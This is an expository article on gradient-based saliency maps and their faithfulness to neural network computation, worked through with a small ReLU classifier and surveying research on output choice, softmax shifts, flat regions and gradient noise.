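# Gradient-based saliency maps and their faithfulness to what a neural network computes

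## What a saliency map is and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of a neural network's input, meant to show how much that part mattered to the network's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the map is an image of the same size that is bright where the scores are high. Someone might compute one to see whether a network labelled a picture "dog" because of the dog or the lawn behind it.

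Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, dates the demand for these tools to 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Models that people could interpret directly combined a few meaningful quantities, such as age or weight, in a simple way. AlexNet put pixels, which mean little individually, through a computation too long to follow, so any explanation had to come from analysing the trained network.

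The maps discussed here all start from the gradient, which measures how strongly an output responds to each input. Researchers often call such maps faithful. A recent example is the map in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), which is the sum of the gradients of all a network's outputs, called a centroid. Whether a map is faithful depends on what it should agree with, and the literature has at least three answers.

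### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them.

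The running network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 1)
h2 = max(0, x2)

From these it computes two logits:

f1 = 3h1 + h2
f2 = −3h1 + h2

The operation max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Practical networks stack many layers of these units and learn their weights from data, but the weights here are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

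At x = (2, 1) both hidden units equal 1, so the logits are 4 and −2, and softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 0.998. The input x2 adds the same amount to both logits, so their difference, f1 − f2 = 6h1, depends only on x1. Class 1 wins when x1 is above 1, and the two classes tie when x1 is at or below 1.

The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per input. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 increases f1 by 0.03, a slope of 3. Raising x2 by the same amount increases f1 by 0.01, a slope of 1. So the gradient of f1 at this point is (3, 1), and the gradient of f2 is (−3, 1). Stacking the gradients gives the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per output. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, J has 1,000 rows of 120,000 slopes. Backpropagation, which also computes the slopes used in training, gives one row of J in a single backward pass through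 the network.

### Why the gradient describes a ReLU network exactly, up to a point

Every ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off. While no unit switches, the network does nothing except multiply by fixed weights and add constants, so it is an affine function:

f(x) = Jx + b

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the matrix in this formula is the Jacobian. The constant b is the offset. Around (2, 1), the example network has b = (−3, 3) and f1 = 3x1 + x2 − 3.

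Each pattern of on and off units occurs in its own part of the input space, called a linear region. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes these regions as non-overlapping convex polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes without dents, and the network computes one affine function on each. All the logits of a classifier share the same regions, which *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) uses in its proofs. The Jacobian is constant inside a region, but *LipBaB* (2021) notes that it does not exist on a border, where the input to some unit is exactly zero. The network in the running example has four regions.

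| Region | Gradient of f1 | Gradient of f2 | Offset b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 1, x2 > 0 | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, 3) |
| x1 > 1, x2 < 0 | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| x1 < 1, x2 > 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| x1 < 1, x2 < 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Inside a region, the local formula is exact. A different formula applies across the border, and the gradient on the near side does not indicate the change.

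### The proposal of 2013

Researchers used gradients as explanations before deep networks did well at vision. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability at a single data point and called it an explanation vector. A positive entry means that a small increase in that feature raises the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. They worked point by point because a single ranking of features for a whole data set can hide why a particular example got its label. In a classic data set of iris flowers, for instance, one species has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and another has larger ones.

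Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image networks and called the results saliency maps, the name still used. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and argued that the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They therefore took the absolute value of the gradient of one class's logit, and for colour images kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. They also interpreted large values as marking the pixels where the smallest change has the greatest effect on the score, and expected these pixels to lie on the object.

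The method is appealing because it needs only one backward pass, no extra training and no annotation beyond the image labels. The main alternative at the time was to cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. Zeiler and Fergus did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), sliding a grey square over the image and recording the classifier's output at each position. As Bau points out, that takes hundreds of runs per image. Someone also has to choose the shape and colour of the patch.

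Besides the maps themselves, Simonyan and colleagues offered a contest result as evidence. They used each map to start a colour-based segmentation of the image, drew a box around the segment, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner, which was trained on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The group's own entry from the year before, also trained on locations, had an error rate of 50.0%. The maps therefore carried information about where objects were.

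The argument is weakest at its first step, because even for a linear model "importance" has more than one meaning, and the weight measures only one of them.

### Slopes, changes and shares

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the point with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the amount in one investment plus 10 times the amount in another. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. The two rankings are opposite but both correct, because the slope measures the effect of adding another dollar, while the contribution measures how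 much of the total came from each investment.

Because of this ambiguity, a saliency map can be faithful in three senses. It can be faithful to the local slope, meaning that its scores are the rates at which the output changes for infinitesimal changes in the input. It can be faithful to finite changes, so that a reader can use it to work out what happens when a pixel turns black or a loan applicant's income doubles. Or it can divide the output into shares, one per input, that together account for the whole output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that these shares can't be determined by mathematics alone, because a single prediction with many unknown scores has infinitely many solutions.

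The plain gradient is faithful in the local-slope sense by definition, wherever it exists, so establishing this requires only a correct implementation, not an experiment. Taking absolute values, as in the 2013 recipe, keeps the steepness of the slope but loses its direction.

The gradient can mispredict the effect of a finite change. It is a rate, so it has to be multiplied by the size of the change to give a predicted effect, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains. In the running network at (2, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that lowering x1 by 0.5 reduces f1 by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. For lowering x1 to 0, it predicts a fall of 6, to −2, but the actual value is 1, because the unit h1 switches off at x1 = 1 and lowering x1 further has no effect. The gradient is exact for changes up to that point, but it overstates the total effect of lowering x1 to 0 by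 a factor of two.

The gradient at one input does not, by itself, limit how a function behaves some distance away. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who knows the model's prediction at one input and the class of functions the model belongs to. They call the gradient at that input informative if seeing it reduces the number of labelings that the functions still possible can produce on a random sample of points. For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient is not informative, because a function can match any given value and slope at one point and still do almost anything a short way off. If the user also knows that gradients and curvature are low, the gradient becomes informative. The theorem concerns tabular data, and a trained image network is hardly an arbitrary differentiable function, so the gradient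 may well predict finite changes in a particular network. But to assume that it does, the reader needs separate knowledge of how smooth the function is.

A claim that a map is faithful also has to specify the kind of change to the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats the plain gradient and seven other popular methods as approximations of the same function over different neighbourhoods of the input, and proves that none of them can be best over all neighbourhoods. A map that predicts the effect of slight noise may be useless for predicting the effect of turning half the picture grey.

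Scores can also be read as shares of the output. The usual requirement, called completeness, is that they add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at a baseline input such as a black image. Gradients don't generally meet this requirement. In the running network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 1), which adds up to the logit, 4, only because both hidden units happen to equal 1. At (3, 1) the gradient is still (3, 1), but the logit is 7.

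Multiplying each slope by its input gave the right answer for the investments, but here the products do not add up to the logit. At (2, 1) they are 6 for x1 and 1 for x2, a total of 7, while the logit is 4. The missing −3 is the offset. We could assign it to x1, because it comes from the threshold inside h1 and x1 is that unit's only input. In a real network, a hidden unit mixes thousands of inputs, so there is no obvious input to assign the offset to.

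*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no saliency map can both depend only on the affine function of the current region and let a reader recover the output from the map and the input. An affine function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, but a saliency map has only D numbers. A map that behaves like a slope therefore can't account for the whole score. For example, adding 10 to f2 in the running network changes the logits at (2, 1) to 4 and 8, which flips the predicted class but leaves every entry of J the same.

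Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same gap in a trained network. They generated data from the formula Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise and trained a ReLU network on it. The gradient gave X1, X2 and X4 scores close to 1 for every data point, whatever their values. These scores are correct as slopes but useless as an account of what each variable added to a given prediction, since X2 alone contributes 2 on average and varies widely. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the well-known disagreement between saliency methods arises because the methods measure different things, more than because some are bad.

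A map with proper shares need not predict the effect of finite changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. They prove that, for reasonably rich classes of models, a user of such a method can do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output. A positive share does not even guarantee a positive slope, so the plain gradient is more reliable for questions about very small changes.

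### Plausibility

A saliency map can look right without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

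Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need one. They also reject users' performance as a measure. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had no connection with how the model worked.

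They object to human-made correct answers for the same reason, and the objection applies to the 2013 localisation contest. A box drawn around a dog records where the dog is. If a network recognised dogs by their leads and lawns, a faithful map would highlight those and miss the box. The contest result therefore supports the maps as an easy way of finding objects, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the network relied on the bright pixels. Confusing the two is common, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* bluntly sums up a good deal of evaluation in the field as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already".

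Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both the distinction and the graded view. Grading makes sense for finite changes, where a map can be nearly right over one range and badly off over another. It is less useful for the local slope, which a correctly computed gradient gives. A gradient map can be faithful only to the input-output map (the function from inputs to outputs), not to the network's "reasoning", because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient everywhere, even if their insides are quite different.

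Even there, the gradient describes only the output being differentiated. The gradient of f1 at (2, 1) gives x2 a third of x1's score. This is correct for f1, because raising x2 raises f1. But raising x2 also raises f2 by the same amount, and no value of x2 can change the class.

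## Choosing which output to differentiate

Before computing a saliency map, someone has to settle on a single number to differentiate: a logit, a probability, or some combination of them. Whatever they pick, the map has the form

Jᵀv = v1∇f1 + v2∇f2 + … + vC∇fC

where C is the number of classes, ∇fk is the gradient of the k-th logit (row k of the Jacobian), and v is a list of C weights. Setting v = (1, 0) in the running network gives the gradient of f1, and v = (1, −1) gives the gradient of f1 − f2. For a nonlinear function of the logits, such as a probability, the chain rule supplies the weights: vk is the slope of that function with respect to the k-th logit. Every choice costs one backward pass.

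| Output differentiated | v at (2, 1) | Map at (2, 1) | What the map measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | Change in class 1's raw score |
| f1 − f2 | (1, −1) | (6, 0) | Change in class 1's lead over class 2 |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.0025, −0.0025) | (0.015, 0) | Change in the probability |
| Log of that probability | (0.0025, −0.0025) | (0.015, 0) | Proportional change in the probability |
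| f1 + f2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Change in the total of all scores |

In the row for the sum, all of the attribution goes to x2, even though x2 cannot affect the class. The contrast gradient (the gradient of f1 − f2) assigns x2 zero.

Textbooks mostly teach the gradient in the first row but describe it as if it were the one in the third. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses the gradient of the predicted class's score and says that a large value marks a pixel where a small change would most change the prediction. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* says that a positive gradient means a brighter pixel would raise the class probability, which is wrong for x2 in the running network.

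Simonyan and colleagues' reason for using logits came from a different task, generating images that maximise a class's score. They wanted pictures of the class itself, but an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes, and the pictures they got from probabilities were "not visually prominent". Someone asking why a network chose one class over another needs information about the other classes, which using the logit alone leaves out.

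### What a probability's gradient contains

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the slopes of softmax. Write pc for the probability of class c. Its slope with respect to its own logit is pc(1 − pc), and its slope with respect to another logit fs is −pc·ps. In 2022 Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, showed that the resulting map is a comparison between classes:

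∇pc = pc(1 − pc) × [∇fc − Σ αs∇fs]

The sum runs over all the other classes, and αs = ps/(1 − pc) is class s's share of the remaining probability. They call the bracket a weighted contrast. The most probable of the other classes get the most weight, and with only two classes the bracket is the contrast gradient.

The factor in front makes confident predictions look as if nothing in the input mattered. It peaks at 0.25, when the probability is one half, and shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. At (2, 1) it is about 0.0025, which turns a contrast of (6, 0) into a map of (0.015, 0). These small numbers are correct, because a probability of 0.998 has little room to rise.

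Differentiating log pc changes the factor to 1 − pc and leaves the bracket unchanged. The maps for a probability and its logarithm at any one input therefore differ only in scale. This explains why Lerma and Lucas could barely tell the two versions apart in a test with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels.

The gradient of the log-odds, log(pc/(1 − pc)), is the weighted contrast without the factor. The log-odds equal the class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, which is one of the targets that *DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes. In the running network, the gradient is (6, 0) however confident the prediction is.

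### The softmax shift

Adding any function g(x) to the logits leaves the probabilities alone, just as adding a constant does, as long as every logit gets the same one. The factor e^g(x) appears in the numerator and the denominator of softmax and cancels. The gradients of the logits do change, because each gains ∇g. A general map becomes

Jᵀv + (v1 + v2 + … + vC)∇g

The shift does not change a map when the entries of v sum to zero, as they do for a difference of logits, a probability, a log-probability and the log-odds. For a single logit, the entries sum to 1, so the shift adds ∇g to the map. For the sum of all outputs, they sum to C, so the shift adds C∇g.

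Adding g = 5x1 to both logits of the running network raises them at (2, 1) from 4 and −2 to 14 and 8, but class 1 keeps its probability of 0.998. The class gradient changes from (3, 1) to (8, 1), while the contrast gradient stays at (6, 0). With g = −3x1 instead, the class gradient becomes (0, 1). This gives a score of zero to x1, the only input that affects the decision, and a positive score to x2, which doesn't affect it. Neither choice of g changes the classifier's probabilities at any point (x1, x2).

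A suitable choice of g can make one class gradient at a given input equal any picture, but it adds the same ∇g to every other class gradient. The differences between class gradients stay fixed, because f1 − f2 = log(p1/p2) and g leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Comparing classes does not guarantee this protection. *CASE* (2025) takes the gradient of the target class and removes the part that lies along the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with the target. Applied to the input gradients at (2, 1), this rule changes (3, 1) to (0.6, 1.8), which ranks x2 above x1. The corresponding v is (1, 0.8), whose entries sum to 1.8. *CASE* applies the rule inside the network to classes whose gradients overlap, whereas the two gradients here point in largely opposite directions, but projecting out a shared direction is still a different operation from subtracting the rival's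 gradient.

A real image classifier has the same weakness. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas changed a network's logit-based heatmaps without changing its probabilities or its probability-based heatmaps. They also note that the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so further training does not penalize a shift.

### Why class gradients look like anything at all

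Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded from the shift that logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They then had to explain why class gradients in ordinary networks often trace recognisable objects, when they could look like anything if training leaves g free.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that class gradients look structured because the classifier implicitly contains a density model that resembles the real distribution of images. If e^fc(x) is proportional to the probability density of seeing image x together with label c, Bayes' rule gives the ordinary softmax formula for the probability of the label. If the classes are also equally common, the gradient of fc is the gradient of the log-density of images of class c, so it points towards more typical examples of that class.

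An exact identity shows how much of a class gradient this could account for. Every logit equals the log-probability of its class plus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. On the density reading, the second term is the log-density of the image whatever its class, up to a constant, and it is the only term that a shift changes. At (2, 1) the class gradient splits like this:

(3, 1) = (0.015, 0) + (2.985, 1)

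Almost all of it comes from the second term. The same tends to be true for any confident prediction, because the gradient of the log-probability is then close to zero.

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was a standard network. To the second they added score matching, a method that fits the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data. It penalises a logit for a steep gradient at a training image, or for rising when noise is added to the image, which pushes the logit towards a local peak at each real image. The third had a penalty designed to make the model's density worse, and the fourth had a penalty on the size of the gradient alone. Test accuracy was 78.0% for the standard network and between 72.2% and 76.6% for the others.

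They checked the densities by generating samples from random inputs, using gradient ascent on each network's logits, and classifying the samples with a separately trained network. This classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of samples from the standard network, 73% with score matching and 16% with the opposite penalty. To check the maps, they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured accuracy, reasoning that a good map should give low scores to pixels the network doesn't need. Accuracy was again highest with score matching and lowest with the opposite penalty.

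These results fit the hypothesis but don't settle it. Penalising the gradient's size scored 80% on the generated images, higher than score matching, although that penalty doesn't involve a density. Score matching includes a gradient penalty of its own, so smoothness could explain much of the improvement in both. The standard network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which counts against the claim that its gradients look good because its density is good.

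A network trained with score matching might tolerate missing pixels better than a standard network. To control for this, they also used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's input. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did better on this test than the standard network's own gradient. Because a map computed from one network is not the local slope of another, the better results must reflect something else, perhaps information about where objects usually are. This is consistent with the density account, and it gives a reason to doubt that a map which does well on the test describes the particular network under study.

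Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients for interpretation where they can. Their proof supports this advice for questions about the decision, whether or not the density account is right. They also warn that gradients of the loss, which the shift doesn't affect, can change a lot while the loss hardly changes at any input. For example, a ripple 0.001 high that repeats quickly enough can add a slope of 10. The contrast gradient has the same weakness.

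### How much the choice matters in trained networks

Even in an unmodified network, a class's logit can rise without a matching rise in its probability. Wang and Wang tested nine standard image classifiers by changing every pixel slightly in the direction of its sign on the map. Following the class gradient raised the logit, but the gain in the logit did not track the probability or the accuracy. Following the weighted contrast raised both. This is partly expected from calculus, since each gradient points towards an increase in its own output, but it also shows that the part of the gradient shared between classes is large in ordinary networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found the same pattern after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that the actual limit on the pixel changes was three times the published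 one.

The gap is wider in a test on bird photographs where the network was uncertain between two species. Wang and Wang computed Grad-CAM maps for the less likely species, which had 29% of the two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the areas with positive scores for that species. With logit maps, its share rose to 41%, but keeping only the areas with negative scores gave 42%, so the signs of the scores carried almost no information about this decision. With probability maps, the two figures were 78% and 14%. Eriksson and colleagues found 46% and 40% with logit maps, and 76% and 20% with probability maps.

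Both teams also tried subtracting the plain average of all the other classes' gradients. The entries of v add up to zero, so the shift does not affect this map, but it looked almost the same as the logit map. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to the small factor of 1/(C − 1), but that factor only turns a sum into an average. For the average to be small, the other classes' gradients must largely cancel, as Wang and Wang suggest.

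Language models make the choice harder to ignore, because each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words) is a class. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", and it continued with "barking". Methods that explain one output usually give the top score to the last token, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". But when they asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they asked why it preferred "barking" to "walking", "stop" stood out.

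On sentences where grammar dictates the right word, contrastive maps generally ranked the word responsible for that choice higher than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. This test measures agreement with what a linguist expects, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with a map made by multiplying the gradient by the input, and 65.6% with the contrastive version of that map. The difference between the two maps amounts to about 13 answers in 800.

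### From gradient to picture

A gradient is a list of signed numbers that must be processed into an image. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced most of Wang and Wang's figures but could not get similar heatmaps, probably because the original paper did not describe how they were drawn. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) treat this processing and the choice of output as confounders that any fair comparison of methods must hold fixed.

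The usual first step is to take the absolute values of the gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested that this was because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, they found the sign informative. Absolute values can also hide the fact that an input raises one class's score and lowers another's. In the running network, the two competing classes have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), which both become (3, 1), so their maps are identical. *A matter of attitude* (2023) recommends drawing the positive and negative parts as separate maps.

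For the same reason, contrasting two classes requires subtracting their gradients before any other processing. Smilkov and colleagues rescaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and then subtracted. At (2, 1), subtracting the signed gradients directly gives the true contrast, (6, 0). Rescaling them first gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, −1), makes x2 look as important as x1. If we rescale the absolute values instead, the difference is zero everywhere.

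Colour images have three slopes per pixel, one for each channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value, while *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) adds the three absolute values. *There and Back Again* (2020) lists plain sums and vector lengths among the alternatives for merging channels inside a network. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose one pixel has slopes (4, 0, 0) for red, green and blue, and another has (3, −3, 0). The first pixel ranks higher by largest absolute value, 4 to 3, but the second ranks higher by sum of absolute values, 6 to 4. A plain sum measures the effect of brightening all three channels equally, so it gives 4 for the first pixel and 0 for the second, whose red and green effects cancel.

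A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a map without clipping can show little more than one bright pixel. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. In a 200 by 200 image, this gives the 400 highest pixels the same brightness, however much they differ. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 then discards the overall size, so gradients of (0.015, 0) and (6, 0) produce the same image, and a reader can't tell from its brightness whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

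In a language model, each token enters as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its gradient is a list of the same length. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives two common ways to reduce the gradient to one score. The first adds up the absolute values of its entries. This measures sensitivity but not direction, so Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study. The second multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds the results. This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant. A token with embedding (1, −2) and gradient (4, 2) scores 6 by the first method and 0 by the second.

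### Matching the output to the question

The contrast gradient is the right choice for explaining why a network predicts one class rather than another. The caption should name the rival class, since a different rival gives a different map. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the same difference of logits to score human-readable concepts instead of pixels. When there is no particular rival, the log-odds of the class against all the others is better than the probability, because its gradient has the same pattern but doesn't fade as the network becomes confident.

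The gradient of the probability is useful when the size of the change in probability matters. For example, if a medical system raises an alarm at a probability of 0.9, a doctor may want to know how close a small change in the scan would bring the output to that threshold. Small gradient values are informative in this case, and rescaling the map would discard their magnitude.

A single logit is a reasonable choice for finding an object in a picture, and Wang and Wang found that logit maps were better at this. It is also a safe choice when there is no softmax, as in a yes-or-no classifier with one output. There the logit is the log-odds, so any shift in it changes the probability. With softmax, the gradient of a class logit correctly gives the slope of that raw score, but the classifier's probabilities do not determine that slope.

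## Taking the gradient at a single input and where it misleads

Computing the gradient of a chosen output takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The forward pass computes the logits and records which ReLU units are on. The backward pass starts from the weights v on the outputs and works towards the input. At each layer of weights, it multiplies the slopes by those weights and adds up the results. At each ReLU, it keeps the slope if the unit is on and sets it to zero if the unit is off.

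For f1 in the running network, v is (1, 0). The steps at two different inputs are:

| Step | At (2, 1) | At (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the outputs f1 and f2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Multiply by the output weights to reach h1 and h2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Apply the ReLUs | (3, 1), both on | (0, 1), h1 off |
| Multiply by the first-layer weights to reach x1 and x2 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |

In matrix form, J = W2 D W1, where W1 and W2 are the weight matrices of the two layers and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The input affects J only through D. Constants such as the −1 inside h1 help determine which units are on, but they don't appear in the product. Most of the gradient's failures come from one of these two facts.

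### Flat regions

At (0.5, 1) both logits equal 1, so the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. Raising x1 to 1.5 would put the class 1 logit ahead by 3 and raise that class's probability to 0.95. Yet the class gradient at the original input is (0, 1), which gives x1 a score of zero. Although h1 connects to f1 with a weight of 3, h1 is off at this input, so no gradient passes through it to x1.

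In a saliency map, this failure appears as a dark patch over an input that matters. Rescaling the map makes it worse by stretching the remaining slopes across the full range of brightness. In this example, the brightest input would be x2, which can't affect the class. The contrast gradient is (0, 0), and readers can more easily recognise this as a flat region if they see the raw numbers.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses two axioms to describe the problem. The plain gradient satisfies the first, which requires a score of zero for any input that the function ignores. It fails the second, which requires a non-zero score for an input that has changed the prediction.

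Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is what raised the output to its maximum. With two inputs, the gradient can also miss the joint effect of a group of inputs. For f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) at the point (1, 1), both slopes are zero. Setting either input to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Srinivas and Fleuret's example from vision is a bicycle, which stays recognisable when any one pixel is removed but not when a wheel is.

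The slopes in all of these maps are correct, because the functions are flat at those points. The mistake is to infer that an input has no effect at all because small changes to it have none. To measure the effect of larger changes, one has to evaluate the network further away, or collect gradients along a path to a reference input.

### Gradients that change from one input to the next

The opposite problem occurs when the gradient changes so quickly that its value at one input doesn't help predict its value at a nearby one. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using ReLU networks with random weights, 200 units per hidden layer, and a single number as input and output. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients,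 but with 24 layers it resembled white noise.

The gradients at two different inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper. A gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that, for a typical pair of inputs, half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. The chance that a path contributing to the first gradient also contributes to the second therefore halves with every layer. Under this assumption, they prove that the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L after L layers, or about 1/17,000,000 for 24 layers.

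Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let gradients bypass the switches. Combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, they slow the decay of the correlation to roughly 1/√L. For such a network with 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies what each layer adds by 0.1. Results from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs were consistent with this. At 50 layers, the gradients of networks without skip connections had lost the structure visible at two layers, while those of networks with skip connections still had it.

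These results are weak evidence about any particular trained classifier, because they concern networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. They do bear on centroids, because for convenience the theorem uses the slope of the sum of all the outputs, which Walker and colleagues turn into a map. Summing the outputs does not prevent shattering, at least at the start of training.

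A second argument, which also applies to trained networks, is that a ripple too small to matter in the output can still have a steep slope. A ripple of height a that repeats k times per unit has a slope of up to 2πka, so faster ripples of the same height are steeper. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove more generally that taking a gradient amplifies fast variation, and offer this as one reason plain gradient maps look scattered and noisy.

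The ripple is part of the function, so it belongs in the gradient. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, likewise attribute noisy maps to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods that produce smoother maps describe a substitute for the network, which makes the maps somewhat less faithful. But even a correct slope is useless for predicting the effect of a change of 0.1 if it holds over a distance of only 0.001.

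### Grids left by downsampling

Some noise in gradient maps forms a grid or checkerboard. This noise comes from layers that shrink the image and is too regular to be caused by shattering.

A convolution slides a small window of weights over the image. With a stride of 2, the window moves two pixels at a time, so it applies different weights to different pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a 16 by 16 image and a two-by-two window holding the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every two-by-two block and −1 at the fourth, whatever the image shows.

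Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced a similar pattern to max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so it sends the whole gradient back to one position. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, fine-grained noise rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy behaved much the same, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, clearly reduced the noise.

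The grid may be an artefact that can be filtered out. Muzellec and colleagues found support for this when they used gradients to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. Removing the finest detail from the gradient hardly increased the error, whereas shuffled, random or all-zero gradients gave much larger errors.

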